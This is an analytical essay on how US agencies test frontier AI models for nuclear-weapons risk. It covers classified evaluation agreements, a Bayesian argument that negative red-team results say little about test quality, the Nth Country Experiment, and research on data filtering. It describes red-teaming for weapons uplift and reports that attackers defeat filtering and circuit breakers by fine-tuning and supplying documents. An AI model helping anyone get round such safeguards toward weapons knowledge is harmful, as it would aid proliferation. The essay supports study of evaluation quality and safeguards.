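The AI Safety Institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is still part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

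The new agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency expert group that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. This would be a sensible route for nuclear tests. CAISI would arrange access to a model, and the NNSA would ask the questions whose answers are secret. NSM-25 was still in force when CAISI signed the agreements, so nuclear risk was still DOE's responsibility.

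The announcement does not mention the NNSA or nuclear weapons, and the 40 evaluations could all have been about other dangers. Google DeepMind and xAI have signed agreements that permit classified testing, but this does not show that the NNSA or anyone else has tested Gemini or Grok for nuclear risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has a group working on nuclear risks, which it describes in *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Forum so that other companies could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A company could take part in that work without ever giving the NNSA a model to test.

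### The orders of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a new system of classified testing, but only for cyber capabilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The director of the NSA uses this process to decide whether a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

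The order does not list DOE among the responsible agencies, though it allows them to coordinate with others "as appropriate". If a model is good at physics and engineering but unremarkable at hacking, the NSA might never designate it as covered, so the early access would not apply. The most capable general-purpose models tend to be strong in both areas, and the NNSA could ask to join the testing of any model that qualified. But the NNSA would then depend on access arranged for another purpose, and dividing a month between cyber specialists and nuclear experts would leave little time for either.

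The Congressional Research Service says that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that the review period may be too short to find the risks. Both points apply to nuclear testing.

Three days later Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11, which is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", and the public text contains no duty to test models for nuclear or radiological risks. The 30-day limit, the instruction to test modified models and the yearly statement on the adequacy of the methods therefore lapsed with the old memorandum. DOE's first yearly assessment was due in July 2025. If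 DOE delivered it on time, the next was not due until after the requirement had ended.

The testing that NSPM-11 requires is mostly of AI for national security use. The memorandum tells the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to standardise how they test such AI, including whether it is reliable and secure. A model could pass these tests and still give a stranger useful advice about nuclear weapons. The memorandum also gives the Secretary of Energy a part in forming partnerships with AI companies to protect American AI from theft and attack, including by rivals who copy a model by training their own on its answers. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, but an exercise to see whether someone can steal a model would not show what the model knows about weapons.

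The tests may have continued despite the loss of the written duty. The NNSA began them before NSM-25 existed, and NSPM-11 leaves agencies' legal powers intact. The new memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, to deal with "sensitive national security issues". Testing AI models for nuclear risk would fit that description well. If the annex assigns this work to the NNSA, the public would not be able to see the deadlines or the standard of testing that it sets.

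NSPM-11 may allow agencies to keep testing models from a developer that is out of favour with the government. It directs agencies to end contracts for national security systems with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may have the ability to disable an AI system the military depends on. But the head of an agency can make exceptions for up to a year, and the memorandum lists "test and evaluation arrangements" as a possible reason. The Secretary of Energy could probably use such an exception to continue the NNSA's tests of Claude if they would otherwise have to end. He would have to report it to the White House in writing within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require him to tell the public.

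## What a negative result shows when the model was never trained on secrets

Heidy Khlaaf argues that if the NNSA's experts questioned a Claude model for a year and found nothing of concern, this would be poor evidence of how good their questions were. Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry. She was a safety engineer at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, when the company was working out how to assess the risks of its coding tool Codex, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*.

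According to the AI Now Institute's summary of a 2025 WIRED article, Khlaaf regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon as "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that a filter to stop nuclear misuse is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

Applied to the NNSA's tests, the argument has five steps:

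1. A language model can do only what its training supports.
2. The training data of the model under test contained no sensitive nuclear material.
3. The model would therefore have produced nothing of concern, whatever the experts asked.
4. Finding nothing therefore does not show that the prompts were comprehensive, meaning that they covered most of the range of dangerous requests and tasks.
5. Safeguards that rely on the result are therefore weak.

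### What the missing data would explain

Khlaaf states the premise about training more strongly in a paper with Myers West and Whittaker (2024). *Mind the Gap* says that the neural networks behind current models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". Roughly, a model can handle problems that resemble its training examples and will fail on the rest. But a weapons calculation that appears in no textbook may still consist of steps that are all in textbooks, and the premise doesn't settle whether such a calculation resembles the training examples closely enough for a model to solve it.

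*Mind the Gap* also accepts that military capabilities may emerge from data already in commercial models. Its concern is personal data, which companies collect for purposes such as advertising and which an army could use to choose targets. This is consistent with the premise, since the model would be using data it has, but it makes it harder to argue that a model without secrets is safe. In the same way, individually harmless facts about physics might together help someone make a weapon. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and that the government classified his work. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model can do the same.

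Apart from leaks, the training data probably held little or no sensitive material. One piece of evidence is that the weapons laboratories are building a shared AI model because commercial ones don't meet their needs. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to the NNSA's mission because they lack access to the laboratories' specialised data. He is in a good position to know, though he was also explaining why his own project was needed. He was judging the models as assistants to weapons scientists, and a model that falls short in that role could still teach a beginner a great deal.

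If the NNSA trained a model further on Restricted Data before testing it, the premise that the model was never trained on secrets would be false. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has said publicly whether the agency ever did this to Claude.

Even if both premises are true, the model could still have produced something of concern. Ruling that out requires assuming that every dangerous answer depends on sensitive material. That assumption is reasonable for disclosure, because a model can't leak a secret it doesn't contain, but much less reasonable for practical help, which may require nothing secret. So if the experts looked for both and found neither, the missing data would explain only why the model disclosed no secrets. Its failure to give practical help would need another explanation, such as its refusals, its limited ability or the experts' choice of tasks.

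### Three conclusions from one result

People might take a negative result as evidence that this model, as tested, is not dangerous, that the test set (all the prompts, tasks and red-teaming sessions in the evaluation) was comprehensive, or that later models will be safe.

Suppose an engineer sweeps a field with a landmine detector and finds nothing. If no army has ever been near the field, it is almost certainly safe to walk on. But the engineer has learned hardly anything about whether the detector works, and nothing about whether the next field, which may have been on a front line, is safe.

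Khlaaf's argument partly supports the conclusion that the tested model is safe, since a model without secrets can't disclose any. A developer could use her first two premises to reassure the public about Claude 3 Sonnet without mentioning the NNSA. That reassurance would cover only the model as the experts tested it.

If the model contained no secrets to find, a negative result is not evidence that the test set was comprehensive. Weapons scientists would have found nothing whether they questioned the model carefully for a year or carelessly for an afternoon.

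Later models will have different training data and more ability, so each needs its own test. The obvious choice for the NNSA is to reuse the questions it already has. But if those questions were poor and officials had come to trust them because a series of harmless models passed, they would go on trusting them when a dangerous model passed too.

### The result in numbers

Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has a dangerous capability. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects the capability if the model has it. For simplicity, we assume that the experts never mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one.

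Now imagine 1,000 models with *p* = 0.10, so that 100 are dangerous and 900 are not. A test with *s* = 0.9 catches 90 of the dangerous ones and misses 10. That leaves 910 models with a negative result, of which 10 are dangerous, or about 1.1%. A test with *s* = 0.3 misses 70, so 70 of the 970 models that pass are dangerous, or about 7.2%. In general, the probability that a model is dangerous after a negative result is

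*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

The numerator is the chance that a model is dangerous and the test misses it, and the denominator is the chance of a negative result, whether correct or not. A negative result is therefore always somewhat reassuring if the test has any sensitivity. How reassuring it is depends on *s*, which outsiders don't know.

An outsider can learn very little from a negative result about which test set the NNSA used. Suppose the outsider thinks it equally likely that the NNSA used the good test set (*s* = 0.9) or the poor one (*s* = 0.3). The good set gives a negative result for 910 of the 1,000 models and the poor set for 970. After a negative result, the probability that the NNSA used the good set falls from 50% to 910 / (910 + 970), or 48.4%.

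It goes down because a better test is more likely to find something. So finding nothing is weak evidence that the test was poor, and under these assumptions it can never be evidence that the test was good. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

| Probability that the model is dangerous, before the test | After a negative result with the good set | After a negative result with the poor set | Probability that the NNSA used the good set |
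|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 7.2% | 48.4% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 49.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Khlaaf describes the case in the bottom row. If the model cannot be dangerous, both test sets are certain to find nothing, so the result doesn't change the outsider's opinion of them. She is therefore right that a negative result doesn't show that the prompts were comprehensive. Her conclusion would also hold if the model's training data had been full of secrets, because a negative result would then have suggested that something was wrong with the prompts.

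A long run of negative results doesn't help either. If the NNSA used the same set on ten unrelated models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and found nothing in any of them, the probability that it was using the good set would fall to about 35%. Successive versions of Claude are closely related, so the probability would still fall, but by less.

The table also shows why the quality of the test set matters more as models improve. If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous before testing, a negative result lowers that to 0.7% with the poor set and 0.1% with the good one, and most people would call both low. If the chance starts at 50%, a negative result lowers it to 41% with the poor set and 9% with the good one.

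An outsider who doesn't know which set the NNSA used has to average over both. At a starting probability of 10%, 80 of the 1,880 negative results across the two sets come from dangerous models, so the outsider should put the probability that the model is dangerous at about 4.3%. Learning that the NNSA had used the good set would lower this to 1.1%, which is proportionally larger than the reduction from the negative result itself.

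Whether 1.1% is low enough is a separate question. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI developers choose their own standard. They contrast this with nuclear power, where elected representatives and regulators helped decide how much risk was tolerable before engineers set out to prove that a plant met the limit. Once a limit is set, one can calculate the sensitivity a test needs. If the starting probability is 10%, the test must catch about 91% of dangerous models to meet a limit of 1%, and about 99.1% to meet a limit of 0.1%.

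Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale of Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use to grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%. A test that missed one dangerous model in ten would barely meet the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because the scale is meant for things like emergency shutdown systems rather than examinations, but it gives some idea of how far asking a model many questions falls short of the evidence that safety engineers like Khlaaf are used to.

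These values of *p* and *s* are invented. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published an estimate of either, and reasonable people could disagree about *p* by a factor of a hundred. But the conclusion about the test set depends only on the assumption that a better test is more likely to detect a dangerous model.

A test may be much better at detecting one kind of danger than another, and the calculation hides this difference. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 models could disclose secrets and another 80 could give dangerous practical help. A test set that consisted mostly of questions with classified answers might catch 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. It would miss 2 models that disclose secrets and 64 that give practical help, so about 6.8% of the models that passed would be dangerous. Setting *p* to zero because the model has no secrets would overlook those 64.

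### Replies to Khlaaf

The public doesn't know whether the NNSA's result was negative. Anthropic's announcement of the classifier describes a year of red-teaming but doesn't give the outcome. It says that the NNSA's list of risk indicators was "informed by" the red-teaming, so the experts learned something from the sessions, but they could have learned it from the model's mistakes as easily as from its successes. Anthropic kept releasing models, which suggests that the NNSA didn't report anything alarming enough to stop a release. The model may have given no useful answers, or a few partly useful ones that fell short of some threshold.

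This reply doesn't refute Khlaaf, because her claim is about what would follow if Claude had never had access to secrets. That claim can be true whatever the NNSA found, and it would still be a reason not to cite a negative result as proof of a thorough test. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cite the result that way or claim that the NNSA's prompts were comprehensive, but readers might infer from the result that the test was thorough.

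The NNSA experts who grade the answers know the secrets even if the model doesn't, which is a good reason to think that their test set might be comprehensive. They know which steps have held up real weapons programmes, and they could recognise a correct answer to a question that a private company wouldn't know how to ask. But their knowledge was just as good a reason before they tested anything, so a negative result adds no evidence that the test set is comprehensive.

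If a model knows little, the experts may be unable to develop a good test. Many of the most searching questions presumably follow up on an answer that was nearly right. If the answers are plainly wrong from the start, the expert has nothing to follow up and moves to another subject. After a year of this, the NNSA might have many opening questions but few of the follow-ups that would draw out what a more capable model knows. This is a guess about how the sessions went, but if it is right, the experts would have learned less about testing as well as about Claude.

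Expert testers can also leave something out. People who have spent their careers on American designs might overlook a cruder route that an amateur would try first. In an open field, other specialists would point out the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this problem with the classified cyber tests that Trump ordered in June 2026. In those tests, the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside party with the right expertise can catch errors. The NNSA's position looks similar, since its own experts appear to write the nuclear questions and grade the answers.

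Nobody can judge whether the test set is comprehensive without knowing what it was supposed to cover. Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI testing unfavourably with aviation, where an authority certifies a particular design against particular requirements rather than vehicles in general. They argue that probing a model for harmful output can't establish that it meets a safety requirement if nobody has specified the context in which the harm would occur. A set of questions that is comprehensive for assessing the risk from a state with a reactor may be nearly useless for assessing the risk from a lone amateur with a stolen radiation source. Anthropic's public description of the threat is too vague for outsiders to say what full coverage would be.

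Anthropic justifies the work by pointing to future models. In its announcement, it says it expects models to become more capable and needs to keep monitoring whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge. In October 2024, in a passage that Princeton CITP quotes, Anthropic wrote that about a year earlier it had warned that frontier models might pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years, or between late 2025 and late 2026. It now believed it was "substantially closer to such risks".

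Testing a model that posed little risk was still worthwhile, because the NNSA and Anthropic could use the test to work out the legal and practical arrangements before the results mattered.

It is a much weaker answer to Khlaaf's point about the prompts. If the early tests were meant to prepare for dangerous models, the most important thing to know is whether the questions would detect one, and a negative result from a harmless model can't show that. Anthropic would need other evidence about the test set, and that evidence becomes more urgent the more seriously one takes Anthropic's forecast. Khlaaf and her co-authors don't take it very seriously. *Mind the Gap* calls the danger of AI-assisted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons hypothetical and argues that it has drawn attention away from military uses of AI that are already killing people. They may be right about the priorities, but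 someone who gave the forecast only a one in ten chance of being true would still want a test that worked.

### What a positive result would show

A positive result is much easier to interpret than a negative one. If a cleared expert asks a model about a closely guarded step and verifies that its answer is correct, the model can produce that answer. The expert doesn't need to know how many other questions the test set contained or whether they were any good. By contrast, even after ten thousand harmless answers, the next question might have drawn out a dangerous one.

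The verification has to rule out that the model guessed, which is likely enough if the question had only two or three plausible answers. It also has to rule out that the model picked up the answer from the prompt, since an expert who knows a secret can easily hint at it while asking a follow-up. Asking the question again in a fresh conversation, with neutral wording, would address most of these concerns.

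A verified positive result is also evidence that the test set is good, which a negative result can't be. In the earlier example, the good and poor sets had sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the NNSA was equally likely to have used either. The good set is three times as likely to detect a dangerous model, so a detection raises the probability that the NNSA used it from 50% to 75%, for any value of *p* above zero. A negative result at *p* = 0.10 lowered that probability by less than two percentage points.

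OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes some modest positive findings. Before releasing GPT-4, the company had testers probe whether the model could give useful information to people trying to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. In some cases the model shortened the testers' research by several hours without making it less accurate. It could describe common routes to such weapons, including past attempts that had succeeded, and the testers thought its criticism of a plan to acquire one might help the planner. They also noted that it still had weaknesses in this field.

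These findings show that testers can find something of concern in a model that presumably had no classified training data, which is evidence against the idea that such a model would pass any test. They also show that a positive result may mean little. The hours saved may not have been on a nuclear question, and saving a few hours makes almost no difference to a weapons programme that takes years. One verified case proves that a model can give a particular piece of help, but it doesn't establish uplift, which would require that the help make a weapon appreciably more likely.

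### From the tests to the safeguards

Khlaaf's argument ends by inferring weak safeguards from an uninformative test result, and whether that follows depends on how the safeguards were made. Anthropic built its classifier from the NNSA's risk indicators, and a weapons scientist could write a good list of indicators without ever having used a language model. The list might be poor for other reasons, but not because the test result was negative. The inference would hold if Anthropic had instead decided that Claude needed no nuclear protection because the NNSA found nothing.

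Khlaaf's description of the filter as moot is also too strong, though it fits some accounts of the filter's purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as a way to tell a scientist asking Claude about reactors from "a spy probing it for secrets about weapons development". If Claude has no secrets, that spy will learn none, and no filter is needed to stop him. But a spy might also ask Claude to check his calculations or find a fault in his equipment, and the filter could catch those conversations too. It labels what people are trying to do, which they may reveal even if the model can't help them.

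Khlaaf has a separate, better-supported reason for doubting safeguards developed through red-teaming. She and Myers West cite research in which such safeguards repeatedly proved "insufficient and brittle". Training a model to refuse the harmful requests that testers found protects it against those requests and closely related ones, but an attacker can look for others. This objection doesn't depend on what was in Claude's training data, though it would be stronger for a model that contained secrets, because an attacker who got past the safeguards could obtain those secrets.

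## Whether a model can work out what it was not taught

Khlaaf's argument depends on the premise that a model with no secrets in its training data can do nothing dangerous with nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory tested a similar assumption about people by asking a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design a nuclear weapon from the open literature.

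### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested its first bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", the next state to get nuclear weapons. Such a country would have to produce the nuclear material and design the weapon. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), Livermore wanted to know how hard the design would be for "a few capable physicists" with access only to unclassified technology.

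The experiment began in May 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and worked on it half-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, so that even a few would affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. The laboratory gave them Q clearances because any weapon design they produced would be "born classified" (National Security Archive, 2025).

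Senior laboratory staff stood in for the support groups that would have run experiments and some of the calculations for the designers in a real programme. Because a hint from these experts could have spoiled the experiment, they and the designers communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

Livermore had planned for the experiment to last one year, but it took almost three, ending in April 1967. The physicists mostly worked part-time, so they spent three person-years on it, a fifth of a substantial effort under the Manhattan Project guideline.

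The government has blacked out the report's main conclusions but not the designers' own opinion that their final design was credible without a test explosion. Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, later told officials that the experiment had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded, and that both facts were unclassified. Fulton, in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, told State Department colleagues that the physicists had reached a workable design. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling him that the device would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. Nobody built it, so this was the judgment of experts at one laboratory, though they could compare the design with real weapons.

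The premise is therefore false for people. The three physicists used public sources to produce something the government still keeps secret almost sixty years later. When DOE released the documents, it also removed every reference to the publications they had used. It apparently thinks that knowing which open sources to read would itself help someone.

### How far the comparison goes

Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same. He placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. They also had Livermore's computers and a committee of weapons experts to answer their technical requests. A small group with a chatbot would not have the committee and would probably be worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

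The designers learned only part of what they needed from reading. They wrote that a report openly published in 1960 already showed the first of their three levels of understanding. By December 1965 they had a complete early design and expected to finish in a month or two, after some further calculations. Those calculations led to "a completely new level of understanding", and the final design took another year. They could not properly assess the early design until they had reached that level. A model that has read the same literature may therefore have only their starting point.

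In some ways, the experiment was harder than a real programme would be. The physicists at first worked separately and duplicated some effort. They put off asking some questions because they didn't want to look foolish, and spent a lot of time wording the others. Frank thought they had missed the "vital feedback" of defending their ideas before equally talented colleagues. They also chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and said they could have finished the easier one much sooner. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

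The designers also noticed "possible security leaks" at the laboratory and in the open literature, which the report covers in an appendix. A language model trained on much of the web may likewise have picked up an answer from leaked information instead of working it out.

The experiment ended with a design on paper. According to an estimate in one appendix, facilities to produce the nuclear material would have cost around $60 million in 1960s prices and needed several hundred people to run them. The physicists' success is therefore weak evidence that a small group could have made a weapon.

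### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

If a developer removes a dangerous fact from every document in the training data, the remaining text may still imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) used harmless examples to test whether a model could infer a missing fact from the text that remained.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements, each giving the distance between a known city and a hidden one identified only by a label such as "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. They then asked the model which city the label stood for, and it answered correctly 56% of the time on average.

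The model answered without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. It had apparently worked out the location during training and could combine this with other knowledge, for example to choose a typical local food.

The researchers ran four other tests, with mixed results. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a hidden mathematical function could often write down its formula if it was simple, but had more trouble with complicated ones. Others learned from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased. When the training data mixed two functions without labelling either, the models identified them better than chance but performed poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, which suggests that this ability may improve as models do.

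These results show that a model can work out facts that no document in its training data states. But the conditions were very favourable. The model was trained on about 5,000 statements about each hidden city, all similar in form and roughly true. The open literature on nuclear weapons is full of errors and guesses, and only a few documents may relate to any particular secret. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could work out hidden facts about dangerous subjects, which would require much more complex reasoning.

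*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on unreliable sources and reports that models learned more from a source if their other training data agreed with it than if the data contradicted it. A model with this ability might give more weight to the more reliable accounts of a weapon, but it would need some evidence of which accounts those were. For the most closely guarded details, the public record may contain no such evidence.

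Current models can also reason at length before they answer, which the 2024 tests did not allow. A model that failed to infer a fact during training might therefore work it out when asked, by recalling the relevant physics and doing the calculation. This is closer to what the Livermore physicists did, and is probably a more serious challenge to the premise than the hidden-city result.

### Removing a subject from the training data

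Developers can also test the premise by deleting a subject from the training data and measuring what the model can still do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, one on the full data and the others on filtered versions. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

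The filter began with a list of suspicious terms. Its strictest version deleted every document that contained at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the main training data. For the last stage of training, the researchers used a less strict version, which used a small language model to select which of these documents to delete.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous subject when tested without a list of possible answers, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtering was still effective after 10,000.

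This is good evidence for part of Khlaaf's premise, that a model never trained on a subject can durably lack knowledge of it. But the filter removed public documents, and a commercial model trained without classified documents may still have been trained on every open textbook and article on nuclear physics. O'Brien and colleagues also used short questions to test their small models' factual knowledge, and did not test whether the models could work through a long technical problem.

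Anthropic has tried filtering pretraining data to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one on all the data and one on data from which a classifier had removed harmful documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). It did not significantly reduce the models' general abilities.

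The other two-thirds could have come from harmful documents that the filter missed, from harmless science that helped the model reason towards an answer, or from clues in the questions. Clues are a real possibility because both teams took questions from the same public benchmark, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on its biology section. Chen and colleagues don't give a separate result for nuclear weapons, so their experiment can't show how well filtering works for that subject.

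Deciding which documents a filter should remove is also hard. In Anthropic's trials, the classifier that was most accurate on artificial examples did not help when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. A filter for nuclear weapons would have to separate dangerous physics from the physics that reactor engineers and medical students need.

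O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers say they filter their training data, but none gives precise details of what it removes or how well the filtering works. Outsiders therefore don't know how much open nuclear literature a given commercial model was trained on.

### When the model can look things up

Filtering a model's training data can't control what a user gives the model later. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues used summaries of scientific papers to write 1,000 biology questions, meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, even though they had never learned the subject.

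The researchers then added a form of training called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. This stopped the filtered models from using the summaries. But when an attacker both fine-tuned a model and gave it the summary, none of the defences worked.

Finding an answer in a summary is a modest skill, and a user who already has the right document could read it himself. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that a model with a search tool probably offers limited uplift because people can use the search tool directly. This argument is less convincing when the user can find a technical paper but can't understand it or apply it to his own equipment, or when the model can read and compare several thousand papers in an afternoon.

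A model's training data puts no firm limit on what it can help with, because users can give it information it wasn't trained on. A state programme could give a model its own secret test results and engineering drawings, which no developer could have filtered out. In a later post, O'Brien wrote that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't hold up as models become more capable.

### Problems with answers that someone can check

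The best models of 2026 do not fit another of Khlaaf's 2025 remarks, that language models fail at basic mathematics. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model.

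A model that can do research mathematics can presumably handle much of the mathematics in a physics textbook, so it would be unwise to rely on models being bad at arithmetic as a safeguard.

But mathematics is unusually easy to check. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. Developers can also train a model on millions of math problems with known answers and reward it for getting them right, which they can't do for weapon design without the classified answers.

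In other research, models do less well without expert help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had first worked on the questions rejected both results. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Unlike an amateur, a weapons programme would also have findings of its own that it could share with a model.

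Weapon designers check their calculations with computer simulations, called codes, which they have tested against real explosions. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests served to confirm that the codes were reliable. Designers were often happy if a result came within 25% of the prediction. The detailed results are secret, so even if an AI model could write a simulation that ran perfectly and produced a believable number, an outsider would have no test data to compare it with.

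The user's ability to find errors matters a great deal in a long piece of work, because each step can introduce one. In a hypothetical calculation with 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole calculation is right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An expert who catches and corrects four out of five errors reduces the error rate to 1% per step, which raises the chance to 0.99^20, or about 82%. A novice who catches none still has a 36% chance of getting a correct result, and cannot tell whether it is correct.

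A model that makes occasional mistakes may therefore give more help to a state's physicists than to an amateur. That advantage shrinks as models make fewer mistakes and get better at checking their own work. The Livermore physicists also managed without secret test data, so at least some designs do not require it.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The best argument on Khlaaf's side is that a language model can't have learned a skill from text, classified or not, if nobody has written it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which exists in people's skills and judgment rather than in words, equations or diagrams. A cyclist, for example, can ride well without being able to explain how.

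The history gives them some support. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes how the Soviet Union received a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Copying it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer, although it had sent scientists to Los Alamos. The Soviet case is imperfect evidence, because the Soviet Union also had to produce the plutonium in a country devastated by the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but say that the practical problems of making the design work were important too.

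Dennis gives a better example, because it doesn't involve spies or a shortage of material. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed badly. They had tried to build something very different from existing weapons and lacked the experience to do it. According to Dennis, the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapon designer.

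About a decade after those failures, three beginners at the same laboratory produced a workable design without any of the secrets. The two results are compatible because the beginners were trying to design a basic weapon, while the earlier group wanted something new. Nobody had to cast, machine or assemble the beginners' design, so the experiment also left out much of the work in which tacit knowledge matters most. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that their research doesn't rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

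Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. If so, a model could still help such a programme, though the missing tacit knowledge would limit how much. Programmes without experienced people learn by trial and error, and a model could shorten that process by helping them work out why the last attempt failed.

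Tasks can also come to need less tacit knowledge over time. Dennis describes a standard method for copying DNA that at first worked only for one gifted technician in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy. Software and modern machine tools may have done the same for some skills that weapons programmes once had to learn slowly. A model could reduce this need further by explaining how to use the equipment, but it could not supply the feel for a material that comes from years of handling it.

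### Where the premise holds

The premise is sound for disclosure, provided that no leaked documents reached the training data and no user supplies the secret.

The premise fails for compiling public facts, because those facts are already available. The Livermore physicists showed that the open sources of the 1960s were enough for capable people to start from. Testers have to measure whether a particular model can pick out the reliable sources. Removing nuclear topics from the training data might prevent a model from doing so, at least until someone gave it the documents, but excluding only classified material would not.

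Working out something new is the least certain of the four. Models can infer simple facts that nobody told them, and they are now good enough at mathematics that the absence of secrets from their training data is not, by itself, a good reason to expect them to fail. But no public experiment has shown a model deriving a real weapon secret, and without test data it would be hard to tell a correct result from a wrong one. The premise may still hold in practice for the harder problems, but this is not guaranteed, and it will probably become less reliable as models improve.

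The premise does not hold for practical help, which may not require any secrets. Such help is of limited use, especially to an amateur, because the work also takes tacit knowledge, the skills people learn through practice. Training the model on every classified document at Los Alamos would not change this much, since the documents don't contain those skills either.

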